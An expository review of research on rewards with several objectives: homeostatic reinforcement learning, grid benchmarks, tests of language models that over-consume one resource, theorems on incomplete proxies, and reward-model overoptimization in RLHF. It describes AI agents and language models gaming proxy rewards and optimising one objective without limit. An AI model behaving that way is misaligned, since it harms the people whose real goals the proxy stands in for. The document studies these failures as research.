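A robot that gathers firewood has one total that only goes up, but an animal has to maintain several levels, such as the food and water in its body, which fall between meals. Biologists call keeping these levels steady homeostasis. An animal's utility peaks at an intermediate value of each level, because too much food harms it as well as too little. Extra food also doesn't make up for a lack of water.

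Researchers have built simulated animals that must neither starve nor overeat. When one of them does either, the fault is in the reward the designer wrote or in the learner. The designer can find out which by comparing how much reward the animal gets for the harmful behaviour and for eating sensibly. The reward is at fault if the harmful behaviour earns more, but if it earns less, the learner has failed to learn from a correct reward.

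### Reward as the relief of a need

The usual reward for such animals comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They start from the drive, which is the distance between the animal's current levels $h_i$ and its set levels $h_i^*$:

$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert h_i^* - h_i \rvert^{\,n}}$$

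The reward for a meal $K$ is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

With $n = m = 2$, the drive is straight-line distance. Suppose the set levels for food and water are both 20, and a meal adds 6 units of food.

| Animal | Food, water before | Drive before | Food, water after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 14, 12 | 10 | 20, 12 | 8 | 2 |
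| Full and thirsty | 20, 12 | 8 | 26, 12 | 10 | −2 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 14, 20 | 6 | 20, 20 | 0 | 6 |

The same meal gives the hungry animal a reward of 2 and the full one a reward of −2. An ordinary learner can handle this as long as it can observe the animal's levels, which serve the same purpose as the firewood robot's counter. The meal is also worth less to a hungry animal if it is thirsty too, and Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one strong need weakens an animal's interest in satisfying another.

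They prefer exponents with $n > m > 1$ because, under straight-line distance with only one need, a snack of 3 units is worth 3 whether the animal is 3 units short or 30. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single need is the squared distance, so the snack is worth 9 to an animal 3 units short and 171 to one 30 units short.

This reward pays for getting closer to the set levels, not for being close to them, and the difference matters when the designer adds up a whole run. Without discounting, every intermediate drive cancels out, and the total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Suppose one animal with a drive of 10 eats at once, and another waits until the third step. Both earn 10, although the second went hungry for longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first still earns 10 and the second earns 8.1. In general, if the drive stays bounded and $\gamma$ is below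 1,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(D_t - D_{t+1}\right) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_t.$$

The animal can't change $D_0$, so it earns the most reward by keeping the discounted sum of its future drives as low as possible. Keramati and Gutkin prove a version of this result and offer it as a reason why animals discount the future. But the need for discounting comes from their decision to reward changes in drive. A reward equal to minus the drive at every step would penalise a long hunger even without discounting.

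Rewarding changes in drive does have an advantage over that simpler design, which could give an animal more total reward for dying early, as could the insulin reward that Zhao and colleagues rejected. Drive reduction scores an animal that dies as if its drive stayed at its last value forever, so a starving animal that could still recover gains nothing by dying.

The learner can also accept a worse level now to prevent a larger deviation later. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a warning signal. Their body temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but hardly at all by the eighth. When the signal came without the injection on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated animal trained on drive reduction learned to do the same. The simulation shows that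 the reward is enough to produce the behaviour, though not that real brains calculate it.

An animal still has to learn which levels are dangerous without reaching a fatal one. In one simulation, an animal that began 30 units from its set level never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million steps. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals could learn to avoid extremes without experiencing them. But when they simulated 100,000 animals for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. If a deviation of 45 were fatal, at least one would have died while learning.

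### A reward that favours overeating

Keramati and Gutkin also simulate an animal whose reward is wrong. To represent very tasty food, they add a bonus $T$ that doesn't depend on the animal's needs:

$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K) + T$$

Suppose the drive is the squared distance from the set level, each bite adds one unit of food, and $T$ is 6. The first four bites past the set level raise the drive by 1, 3, 5 and 7. An animal that looks only one bite ahead will take the first three, because the bonus exceeds the rise in drive for each.

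In the simulation, an animal that starts 50 units short settles at its set level if it has only ordinary food, but above that level if it has tasty food. This happens because of the bonus for tasty food, not because the learner has failed. The bonus in effect adds a second objective, the number of tasty bites, and more of that is always better. A food objective that peaks at the set level therefore doesn't prevent overeating if the designer adds another reward that rises with eating.

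The reward can also go wrong because it depends on an estimate. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that an animal judges a meal's effect by taste and smell, before digesting it. This could explain why animals like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. Suppose an animal has 14 units of food and enough water, and estimates from the taste that a serving of saccharin contains 6 units. The formula gives a reward of 6 for the serving, but the food level stays at 14, so the next serving earns 6 again. The animal could keep collecting reward while it starved. With real food, it would earn 6 once and then stop.

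Designers still use the framework with larger networks, for example in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024).

### One learner or one for each need

A single learner has a lot to work out when all the needs are merged into one drive. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared such a learner with a modular agent that has a separate learner for each need.

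Their simulated animal lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different place. It sees the squares immediately around it and its own level of each resource. Each level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls by 0.004 at every step. When the animal moves, its levels rise by whatever the new square contains. The resources never run out, so an animal that lingers in a rich spot will overeat one resource while it runs short of the others. Each run lasts 30,000 steps, and the animal has to learn during the run.

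The single learner is a neural network that estimates the return from each of the four possible moves. The modular agent has four smaller networks with about the same number of adjustable parameters in total. Each network receives all the observations but a reward for only one need. The agent adds the four estimates for each move and picks the move with the highest sum. If the food network estimates 3 for left and 0 for right, and the water network estimates 0 for left and 2 for right, the animal goes left.

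After training, the single learner kept its levels close to whatever set level the researchers chose. But it did better when it first spent thousands of steps moving mostly at random, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network explores whenever another network determines the move. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner, and the single learner overshot at first. The researchers tuned the settings for the single learner and used them for both agents, so the tuning can't explain the modular agent's advantage.

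Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner's were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues treat this as evidence that modular learners are more robust, but the two agents had different rewards. The single learner's drive puts all four needs under one root, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. Before the change, if only the food level is off, moving it from one unit away to its set level reduces the drive from 1 to 0. After the change, the fourth level is 15 units away, which adds $15^4 = 50{,}625$ under the root. The same improvement in food then reduces the drive from about 225.002 to 225, so the reward for it is roughly 450 times smaller, while the modular agent's food network still receives a reward of 1.

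So by the paper's formula, the change removed nearly all of the single learner's incentive to meet its other needs. This is an extreme case of thirst making a meal less rewarding. A fairer test would give the single learner the sum of the four separate rewards. If its levels still strayed from their targets, the cause would be the learner rather than the reward.

### Food, water and coins on a small grid

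Roland Pihlakas recommends agents with several targets as a safer design and has built a set of tests for them. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2025) places an agent in a walled five-by-five grid. Four of the environments fully test bounded objectives, with penalties for both too little and too much. One has only food, one has food and water, one adds gold coins, and one adds both gold and silver coins. More coins are always better, but when there are two kinds, the agent is supposed to collect both.

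The environment scores each objective separately. The agent earns points for eating and loses points whenever its food level is below a lower threshold or above an upper one. Water works the same way. The points for eating resemble the bonus for tasty food, so the penalty for excess has to be large enough to outweigh them.

Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three kinds of network. Every combination had 100 trials with about a million training steps each. He also tested GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which had one practice run and one test run of 400 steps on each task. For comparison, he included an agent that moves at random and one that follows hand-written rules. The average scores on maps that the agents hadn't seen before were:

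| Task | Random moves | Best trained network | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water within a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, with gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| The same, with gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

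When more food was always better, the best network and the language model did as well as the hand-written rules. When food was good only within a range, they did about as badly as an agent moving at random. The hand-written rules earned a positive score on the same tasks, so sensible behaviour was possible and scored higher. If the agents trained on the same rewards, they did badly because they failed to learn this behaviour.

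New maps account for only part of the problem. When Pihlakas used the same map for training and testing, the best network's score for food within a range improved to −72.91, still far below 8.20.

The scores suggest that several of these agents starved, although Pihlakas designed the tests partly to catch greedy agents. He doesn't report whether they failed through excess or shortage. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two. On the fixed map, two of the three A2C networks also scored −92.75 with one need, and all three scored −185.50 with two. An agent that never eats or drinks would get the same score every time. An agent that overeats would be very unlikely to, because its score would depend on how soon it found the food, and it can't stand on the food and the water at once.

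GPT-4o mini's score rose by about 16 when there was gold to collect. The agent may have picked up coins and still not eaten or drunk. If so, its total rose while both needs went unmet, and anyone who looked only at the total would have counted this as progress.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas mentions cases in which DQN did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

### Language models that kept on eating

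An agent on a grid has to find food as well as decide how much to eat. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removes the grid and keeps only the decision about how much to eat. At each step, a language model reads its current levels and replies with the amount to consume. Supplies are unlimited, and the target for each level is 100. Each level also changes at random, by between −7 and +5 in the printed logs. The model can't lower a level, so if one is too high, it has to reply with 0 and wait for the level to fall. After each reply, the model receives a reward, which is lower if a level is too far from its target in either direction.

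They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, in ten trials of 100 steps. With one need, both models mostly kept the level close to the target. With two, both pushed one level far above it in some runs, even though the needs didn't affect each other. The worst printed run was one of GPT-4o mini's, in which need A stayed within about 10 units of its target in the printed steps while need B did this:

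| Step | Amount of B consumed | B's level above target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 26 | 20 | 284 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

The reward penalised the excess at every step, so it was not the cause. The task is also easy, since a program that consumes exactly the shortfall, or nothing if there isn't one, would stay close to both targets.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often the models failed, because they wanted to describe the kinds of failure rather than rank models. But their file of annotated logs contains only trials with failures, and one of GPT-4o mini's trials with two needs is on the file's ninth sheet. If each sheet holds one trial, at least nine of the ten trials had some fault. Some of these faults may have been milder than runaway consumption, since the annotations also cover faults such as using only the replies 0 and 7.

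Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that some trials went well to the end, but a model that went wrong usually didn't recover. They also explain that plots of the average are misleading because the failures begin at different steps, and because a run with too much A and another with too much B look balanced when averaged.

Another of their tasks has two objectives, A and B, with diminishing returns. The model can collect ten units per step and should divide them between the two. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a roughly even split but soon collected only A, and it finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. If a unit's value is inversely proportional to the amount already collected, one more unit of B would have been worth seven times as much as one more of A at that point. Telling the models that balance was beneficial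 helped, though some runs still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the models behave like runaway optimisers. They suggest that the models may fall back on maximising because reinforcement learning does so by default, and that earlier training may have simply added up the models' rewards, which would make it acceptable to neglect one objective. Neither idea fits the runs with two needs very well. Supplies were unlimited, so a model that maximised a sum would have raised both levels and asked for an enormous amount at once.

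The models' requests look more like counting than maximising. In the run above, GPT-4o mini's requests for B mostly rose in fives, from 15, 20 and 25 up to 315, 320 and 325. In another run, it cut its requests from 10 to 3, one unit at a time, while B was more than 200 above its target, which a maximiser would not have done. Claude 3.5 Haiku requested 5, 6, 7, 8 and then 9 units of A before it settled on requesting only A. This supports another of the researchers' explanations, that the models continue the pattern of their own recent replies instead of responding to the levels of A and B. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract gives this explanation first, but leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives.

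A simple test would be to remove the models' earlier replies from what they can see. The models don't need those replies, because each message gives the current levels. If the failures disappeared, copying would be the likely cause. If they remained, the models would have a deeper problem with keeping two levels in range.

Both models date from 2024. Neither the paper's February 2026 revision nor the researchers' post reports a rerun on newer models, so the results may not hold for current ones. Even for these two, ten short trials of an artificial task can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in real work.

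If such a failure appeared in a real system, giving the reward a sharper peak would not help, because the reward already peaked in the right place and the model did not follow it. A limit outside the model would help more, such as a program that blocks any request that would take a level above its range, much as the insulin controllers cap each dose.

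## A robot told about only some of what matters

The designers of the simulated animals wrote rewards that covered every need. Many designers can't do this, because some of what people care about is hard to measure, and people forget to mention some of it. These designers have to use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions, a robot that keeps maximizing an incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off, without limit.

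The paper assumes that people always want more of everything they care about. Its main result holds without this assumption. But if too much of an attribute can be harmful, the proxy can also have the wrong shape, and a designer can't fix that by listing everything that matters.

### What the model assumes

The state of the world is a list $\mathbf{s}$ of $L$ numbers called attributes, one for each thing the human cares about. The model has five main assumptions:

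- The human's utility $U(\mathbf{s})$ is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute.
- The attributes share a limit. A state is possible only if $C(\mathbf{s}) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so more of anything uses up some of the limit.
- Each attribute has a lower bound $b_i$.
- The proxy depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. In the main theorems it is continuous and strictly increasing in each of these.
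- The robot changes the world gradually and always stays within the limit. Its proxy score approaches the highest possible value, or grows forever if there isn't one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't argue for the first assumption. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to an earlier version of their paper, says that higher values are more desirable "without loss of generality". This is fair when less of something is always better, since its sign can be reversed, but not when the best amount is somewhere in the middle.

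Even for harms, the minus sign can cause a problem here. Clickbait takes up a reader's attention and leaves her worse off. If the designer enters it as a negative number, increasing the attribute raises utility but lowers the attention used, which violates the second assumption.

Two of the paper's four reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, questioned the first assumption. One called it unjustified, and the other said that the paper relies heavily on assumptions of this kind.

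The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the proxy is the sum of these two and the system starts at (2, 3, 6, 7), with a utility of 18. It may pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, with a utility of 20. But it ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), with a utility of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report a similar rise and fall, and find that utility ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes. (Language models can follow a similar course, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes proxy scores that track quality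 early in training and later come apart from it.)

The loss in this example is limited because an attribute value of −3 uses as much of the limit as a value of 3, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. Strictly speaking, this also violates the second assumption.

### Why the neglected attribute runs out

An example with two attributes makes the proofs easier to follow. Suppose a robot waters a garden from a tank that supplies 10 litres a day, giving $s_1$ litres to the tomatoes and $s_2$ to the herbs. It starts at (1, 9), and the owner's utility is $4\sqrt{s_1} + s_2$. If the proxy is $s_1$ alone, the robot moves water from the herbs to the tomatoes until it reaches (10, 0). Utility rises from 13 to 14 at (4, 6), then falls to 12.65 at (10, 0).

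By the first theorem, if the robot settles, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. The robot can't settle at (8, 2), for example, because it could raise its score by taking a little more water from the herbs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that ending at the lower bound isn't necessarily bad. An owner whose utility was $2s_1 + s_2$ would like (10, 0) best.

The second theorem identifies when the result must be bad. Choose any utility level $u$, however low, and consider the set of possible states that are at least that good:

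$$\{\mathbf{s} : C(\mathbf{s}) \le 0 \text{ and } U(\mathbf{s}) \ge u\}$$

The theorem requires this set to be compact, which here means bounded, for every $u$. In other words, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. If a neglected attribute can also fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes utility below $u$. The proof has three steps:

1. Because the set is closed and bounded, one of its states, $\mathbf{s}^*$, has the highest proxy score in the set. (If the set is empty, every possible state is already worse than $u$.)
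2. Starting from $\mathbf{s}^*$, lower the neglected attribute a little and use what this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy score goes up, because it doesn't depend on the neglected attribute.
3. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must be outside the set and its utility must be below $u$. As the robot approaches the highest possible score, it passes the score of $\mathbf{s}^*$, and every state it visits with a higher score than that is worse than $u$.

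In the garden, the loss is small because the herbs' water can't fall below zero. If the second attribute could fall to −100, as a bank balance can, the robot would end at (110, −100), with a utility of about −58.

The theorem also has a converse. If the set is unbounded for some $u$, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to at least $u$. For example, if utility is $s_1 + s_2$ and the limit is 10, the robot can move units from one attribute to the other indefinitely without changing utility.

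One reviewer argued that the theorem comes close to restating its own condition, which is fair. The more useful question is when the condition holds, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer it with what they call sensitivity:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

An attribute's sensitivity is how much utility it adds for each unit of the shared limit it uses. In the garden, this is $2/\sqrt{s_1}$ for the tomatoes and 1 for the herbs. The two are equal when the tomatoes get 4 litres, which is why (4, 6) is best. The theorem's condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to use of the limit, and increasing an attribute always uses a non-negligible amount of the limit per unit.

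### Leaving things alone, or checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to prevent the loss, assuming that utility is concave (it never curves upwards) and the limit is convex. One is a robot that keeps every neglected attribute at its starting value. The proxy is the true utility function with those values filled in:

$$\tilde U(\mathbf{s}_{\mathcal J}) = U\big(\mathbf{s}_{\mathcal J}, \mathbf{s}^{(0)}_{\mathcal K}\big)$$

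$\mathcal J$ stands for the attributes in the proxy and $\mathcal K$ for the rest. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. But if all the water in the tank is already being used, this robot can't give the tomatoes any more, because the extra water would have to come from the herbs. Another reviewer added that keeping things constant can itself be harmful. If a tree is growing and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot would have to keep cutting it back.

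Alternatively, the human can check the robot at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. Checking alone isn't enough, because a wasteful robot could destroy much of a neglected attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from neglected attributes only what it can use for those in the proxy. If the human puts the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy, such a robot raises utility as long as it stays close to its starting state. The garden's owner could start with the tomatoes, check after every litre and stop the robot at (4, 6).

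Combining the two methods gives a stronger result. If the proxy always covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

The reviewer who raised the growing tree also objected that the human has to know $U$ and $C$ to work out the sensitivities, and that someone who knew $U$ could give it to the robot. This is a serious problem for the guarantee but less so for the general idea, because an owner can see that her tomatoes are dry without being able to write down her utility function.

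### Too much water for the tomatoes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't consider attributes that do harm in excess, but their model is easy to extend to include one. Suppose the tomatoes do best with 3 litres, and the owner's utility is $-(s_1-3)^2 + s_2$. The proxy is still $s_1$, so the robot still goes from (1, 9) to (10, 0). The table compares this utility with three others. The last two columns show how much each bed contributes to the change in utility from start to end.

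| Effect of water on the tomatoes | Utility | Start | Best on the way | End | Tomatoes | Herbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps less and less | $4\sqrt{s_1} + s_2$ | 13 | 14 | 12.65 | +8.65 | −9 |
| Stops helping at 3 litres | $4\min(s_1, 3) + s_2$ | 13 | 19 | 12 | +8 | −9 |
| Harmful above 3 litres | $-(s_1-3)^2 + s_2$ | 5 | 7.25 | −49 | −45 | −9 |
| Always harmful | $-s_1 + s_2$ | 8 | 8 | −10 | −9 | −9 |

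In the first two rows, the tomatoes benefit and all of the loss comes from the herbs. In the third row, utility rises to 7.25 at (2.5, 7.5) and then falls to −49. Overwatering the tomatoes, the only attribute in the proxy, accounts for 45 of the 54 points lost since the start.

The reviewer who mentioned the tree also quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who warned that a system will often set the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Here the variable included in the objective also goes to an extreme and does five times as much damage.

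The main theorem still applies to this owner, because the three steps in its proof require only the proxy and the shared limit, not the owner's utility, to rise with every attribute. But the theorem doesn't distinguish harm to the herbs from harm to the tomatoes, and a designer who blamed only the missing attribute would try to fix the problem by adding it.

### Listing every attribute

Adding the herbs to the proxy doesn't necessarily help. The next table shows where an efficient robot ends up under each of four proxies if the tomatoes do best with 3 litres.

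| Proxy | Covers both beds? | Peaks at 3 litres? | Final state | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | no | no | (10, 0) | −49 |
| $2s_1 + s_2$ | yes | no | (10, 0) | −49 |
| $-(s_1-3)^2$ | no | yes | (3, 7) | 7 |
| $-(s_1-3)^2 + s_2$ | yes | yes | (2.5, 7.5) | 7.25 |

The second proxy leaves nothing out but does as badly as the first. The third leaves out the herbs but comes close to the best result, because once the tomatoes have 3 litres, the robot has no use for more water. This works only because there is enough water to reach the tomatoes' peak. If they did best with 12 litres, the robot would again take all the water.

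An increasing proxy can still lead to the best state if the designer gets the trade-off right. The proxy $\sqrt{10 s_1} + s_2$ always rises with both attributes, yet the robot stops at (2.5, 7.5), because more water for the tomatoes would take too much from the herbs. But suppose rain from the roof begins to supply half of the tomatoes' water, so each litre they get uses only half a litre from the tank. The same proxy, which worked only while water for the tomatoes was scarce enough, now sends the robot to (10, 5), where utility is −44.

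Leaving the neglected attribute alone doesn't prevent overwatering either. If the robot starts at (1, 2) with 7 litres unused and the proxy is $s_1$, it raises the tomatoes' water to 8 litres without taking any from the herbs, and utility falls from −2 to −23. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version avoids this only because their proxy already has the true shape of the utility function.

Regular checks work better, since the owner can see the tomatoes wilting even if she expected more water to help. If she starts from (1, 9) and checks after every litre, she finds that her utility is 7 when the tomatoes get 2 or 3 litres and only 5 when they get 4. But delay does more harm when utility has a peak. If the robot moves five litres before she looks, her utility is −5, ten points lower than at the start. With the utility $4\sqrt{s_1} + s_2$, the same delay would leave her slightly better off than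 at the start.

### Later theory with and without the assumption

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, keep the assumption that more is better. In their model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. People value all of these qualities but measure only some of them. The agent partly shares people's values, so it may put some effort into the unmeasured qualities, but it tends to put in too little.

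For example, suppose two equally important qualities each grow with the square root of effort, and people measure only one of them. If measurement and shared values influence the agent equally, it puts 8 of its 10 units of effort into the measured quality and 2 into the other, when an even split would be best.

Wang and Huang state that their model doesn't apply when people measure every quality, so it can't address a proxy that is complete but has the wrong shape. One of their examples also conflicts with their assumption that all weights are positive. They explain overlong answers as too much effort spent on length when people prefer brevity, but that preference gives extra length a negative weight.

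*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes models without attributes, in which the proxy is the true goal plus an error. If extreme errors are rare compared with extremely good outcomes, optimizing harder keeps helping. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest proxy scores mostly reflect errors, and optimizing further can make things worse.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, drop the assumption completely. The true reward $r^*$ can give any outcome any value between −1 and 1, and in their main theorem, the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. They ask how much information about $r^*$ a proxy $\hat r$ must contain if a very capable agent is to maximize it safely:

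$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest safe average value, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the results when the agent maximizes something unrelated to $r^*$. The number $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two coins with these probabilities of heads.

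If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. That is easy to supply, but Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic cases would require vastly more.

Their main theorem assumes the opposite extreme from monotonicity, so a robot that knows 9 litres is too much for the tomatoes can infer nothing about 10 litres. A utility function with a single peak is much easier to communicate, since the owner needs to specify only the best amount and how quickly utility falls on either side. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, but they think the robot would usually still need far too much information.

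They show that limiting the agent's capability can make even a very uninformative proxy useful, and they call this "Goldilocks' Law" because too little and too much optimization are both worse than the right amount. They leave open whether updating the proxy over time would also prevent catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can prove that updates help because their utility function is smooth, so what the human learns about the current state also applies to nearby states.

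## A chatbot trained on several scores at once

The gardening robot overwatered the tomatoes because its proxy always rose with the amount of water. Chatbot developers run a similar risk. They train a chatbot on several scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and usually add the scores with fixed positive weights.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first take a language model that predicts text and train it to imitate good answers. They then ask people which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

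With several scores $r_i$, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is typically

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y) - \kappa \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The last term penalises answers that the new model $\pi$ is more likely to write than the original model $\pi_0$ was. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much training has changed the model.

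If one of the scores is length in words, with a weight of 0.01, an answer of 600 words earns 4 points more than an equally helpful and harmless answer of 200 words, and one of 6,000 words earns 58 points more. With a negative weight, the best length would be one word. The KL penalty keeps answers from growing forever, but their final length depends on $\kappa$ and on how the original model wrote, not on how long people want answers to be.

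### Too much caution, or only a higher score

Suppose developers train a chatbot to score higher on harmlessness, and users' ratings rise at first and then fall. One explanation is that people want only a moderate amount of caution, and the chatbot now puts three warnings in a recipe for boiled eggs. Another is that the score no longer tracks caution. The reward model may have learned that careful answers often advise the user to consult a professional, so the chatbot gives dangerous instructions and adds this advice.

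The first problem calls for a target level of caution, and the second for a better reward model. Developers could tell them apart with these tests:

| Test | If people want moderate caution | If the score has stopped tracking caution |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answers from beyond the turning point | They really are more cautious | They score higher but are no more cautious |
| Write equally helpful answers with increasing caution and ask people to rate them | Ratings rise and then fall | Ratings keep rising or level off |
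| Train a better reward model for caution and start again | Ratings turn down at the same level of caution | The downturn comes later or disappears |

A score for overall preference can fail only in the second way, because more of what people prefer, all things considered, is better by definition. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied such a score by training a proxy on the judgements of a "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges. Pushing the proxy's score too high lowered the gold score. Since the gold score was the goal in this experiment, the failure must have come from the proxy.

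*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) adds that larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, as predicted in the last row of the table. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimization also tends to decrease when developers retrain the reward model over several rounds.

### Warmth, length and context

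The best evidence of a real peak for a single quality comes from a study of warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to create five versions, from very cold to very warm. The warmer versions were meant to seek a relationship with the user more strongly, for example through humour, claims of emotion and talk about themselves. A check with 297 people found that relationship-seeking rose steadily across the five versions while the text stayed coherent. A fall in ratings at the warm end therefore can't be explained by the setting no longer producing warmth.

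About 2,000 British adults then talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation. On average, they found moderately warm versions the most engaging and likeable. Warmth made no overall difference to how helpful they found the model.

A peak in the average rating doesn't prove any individual's preference has a peak. Suppose half the users rate a cold, a moderate and a very warm version of the chatbot 4, 7 and 7, and the other half rate them 7, 6 and 3. The averages are 5.5, 6.5 and 5. The first group's ratings level off, while the second group's fall as warmth increases, so for the second group the objective has the wrong sign. A company that gives everybody the same chatbot should still choose the moderate version, but one that lets users adjust the warmth could serve both groups better.

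Ratings also depend on when people give them. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points (out of 100) more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers typically use in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

The evidence on length is weaker. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge 15 chatbot answers to reasoning questions. Participants had an estimated 54% chance of noticing that a medium-length answer was wrong, compared with 25% for short answers and 31% for long ones. But only seven answers were wrong, spread across the three lengths, and the medium-length errors may have been easier to spot. The study also didn't measure which answers people preferred, and no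 answer was longer than 150 words.

Even a well-chosen target for caution may not suit every question. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that being helpful may mean doing what the user asks in a creative task but redirecting the user in a dangerous one. A second warning may be welcome in an answer about mixing cleaning products and annoying in one about boiling eggs. Whether more caution is better depends on the question, so neither a single weight nor a single target is enough. Zhou and colleagues accept weighted sums only when the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and can legitimately be traded off.

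### Finding where each score stops helping

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) was an early attempt to locate these turning points for several scores together. The team trained GPT-2, a small and by then old language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched what a person had said next. The other was 1 if the line had the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question, and 0 if it didn't.

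They evaluated the results with a combination of six other measures, three of overlap with the person's wording and three of variety. When they trained the model on either score alone, without the KL penalty, the combined measure rose and then fell. They use the term "proxy point" for the level of the training score at which the combined measure starts to fall.

Training on one score also changes the other, so these runs don't hold everything else equal. For example, suppose quality is $-(a+b-6)^2$, and raising either score by 1 also raises the other by 0.5. Training on $a$ alone reaches the best quality at $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, and training on $b$ alone reaches it at $b = 4$ and $a = 2$. A designer who therefore set both scores to 4 would overshoot the best point and get a quality of −4.

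Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with this by plotting the evaluation against both scores at once and fitting a curved surface to the results, ignoring regions with little data. The surface's highest point differed from the two levels they had found separately, and none of the runs had reached it. They set the targets at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Training towards these joint targets gave better results than training towards the separate ones.

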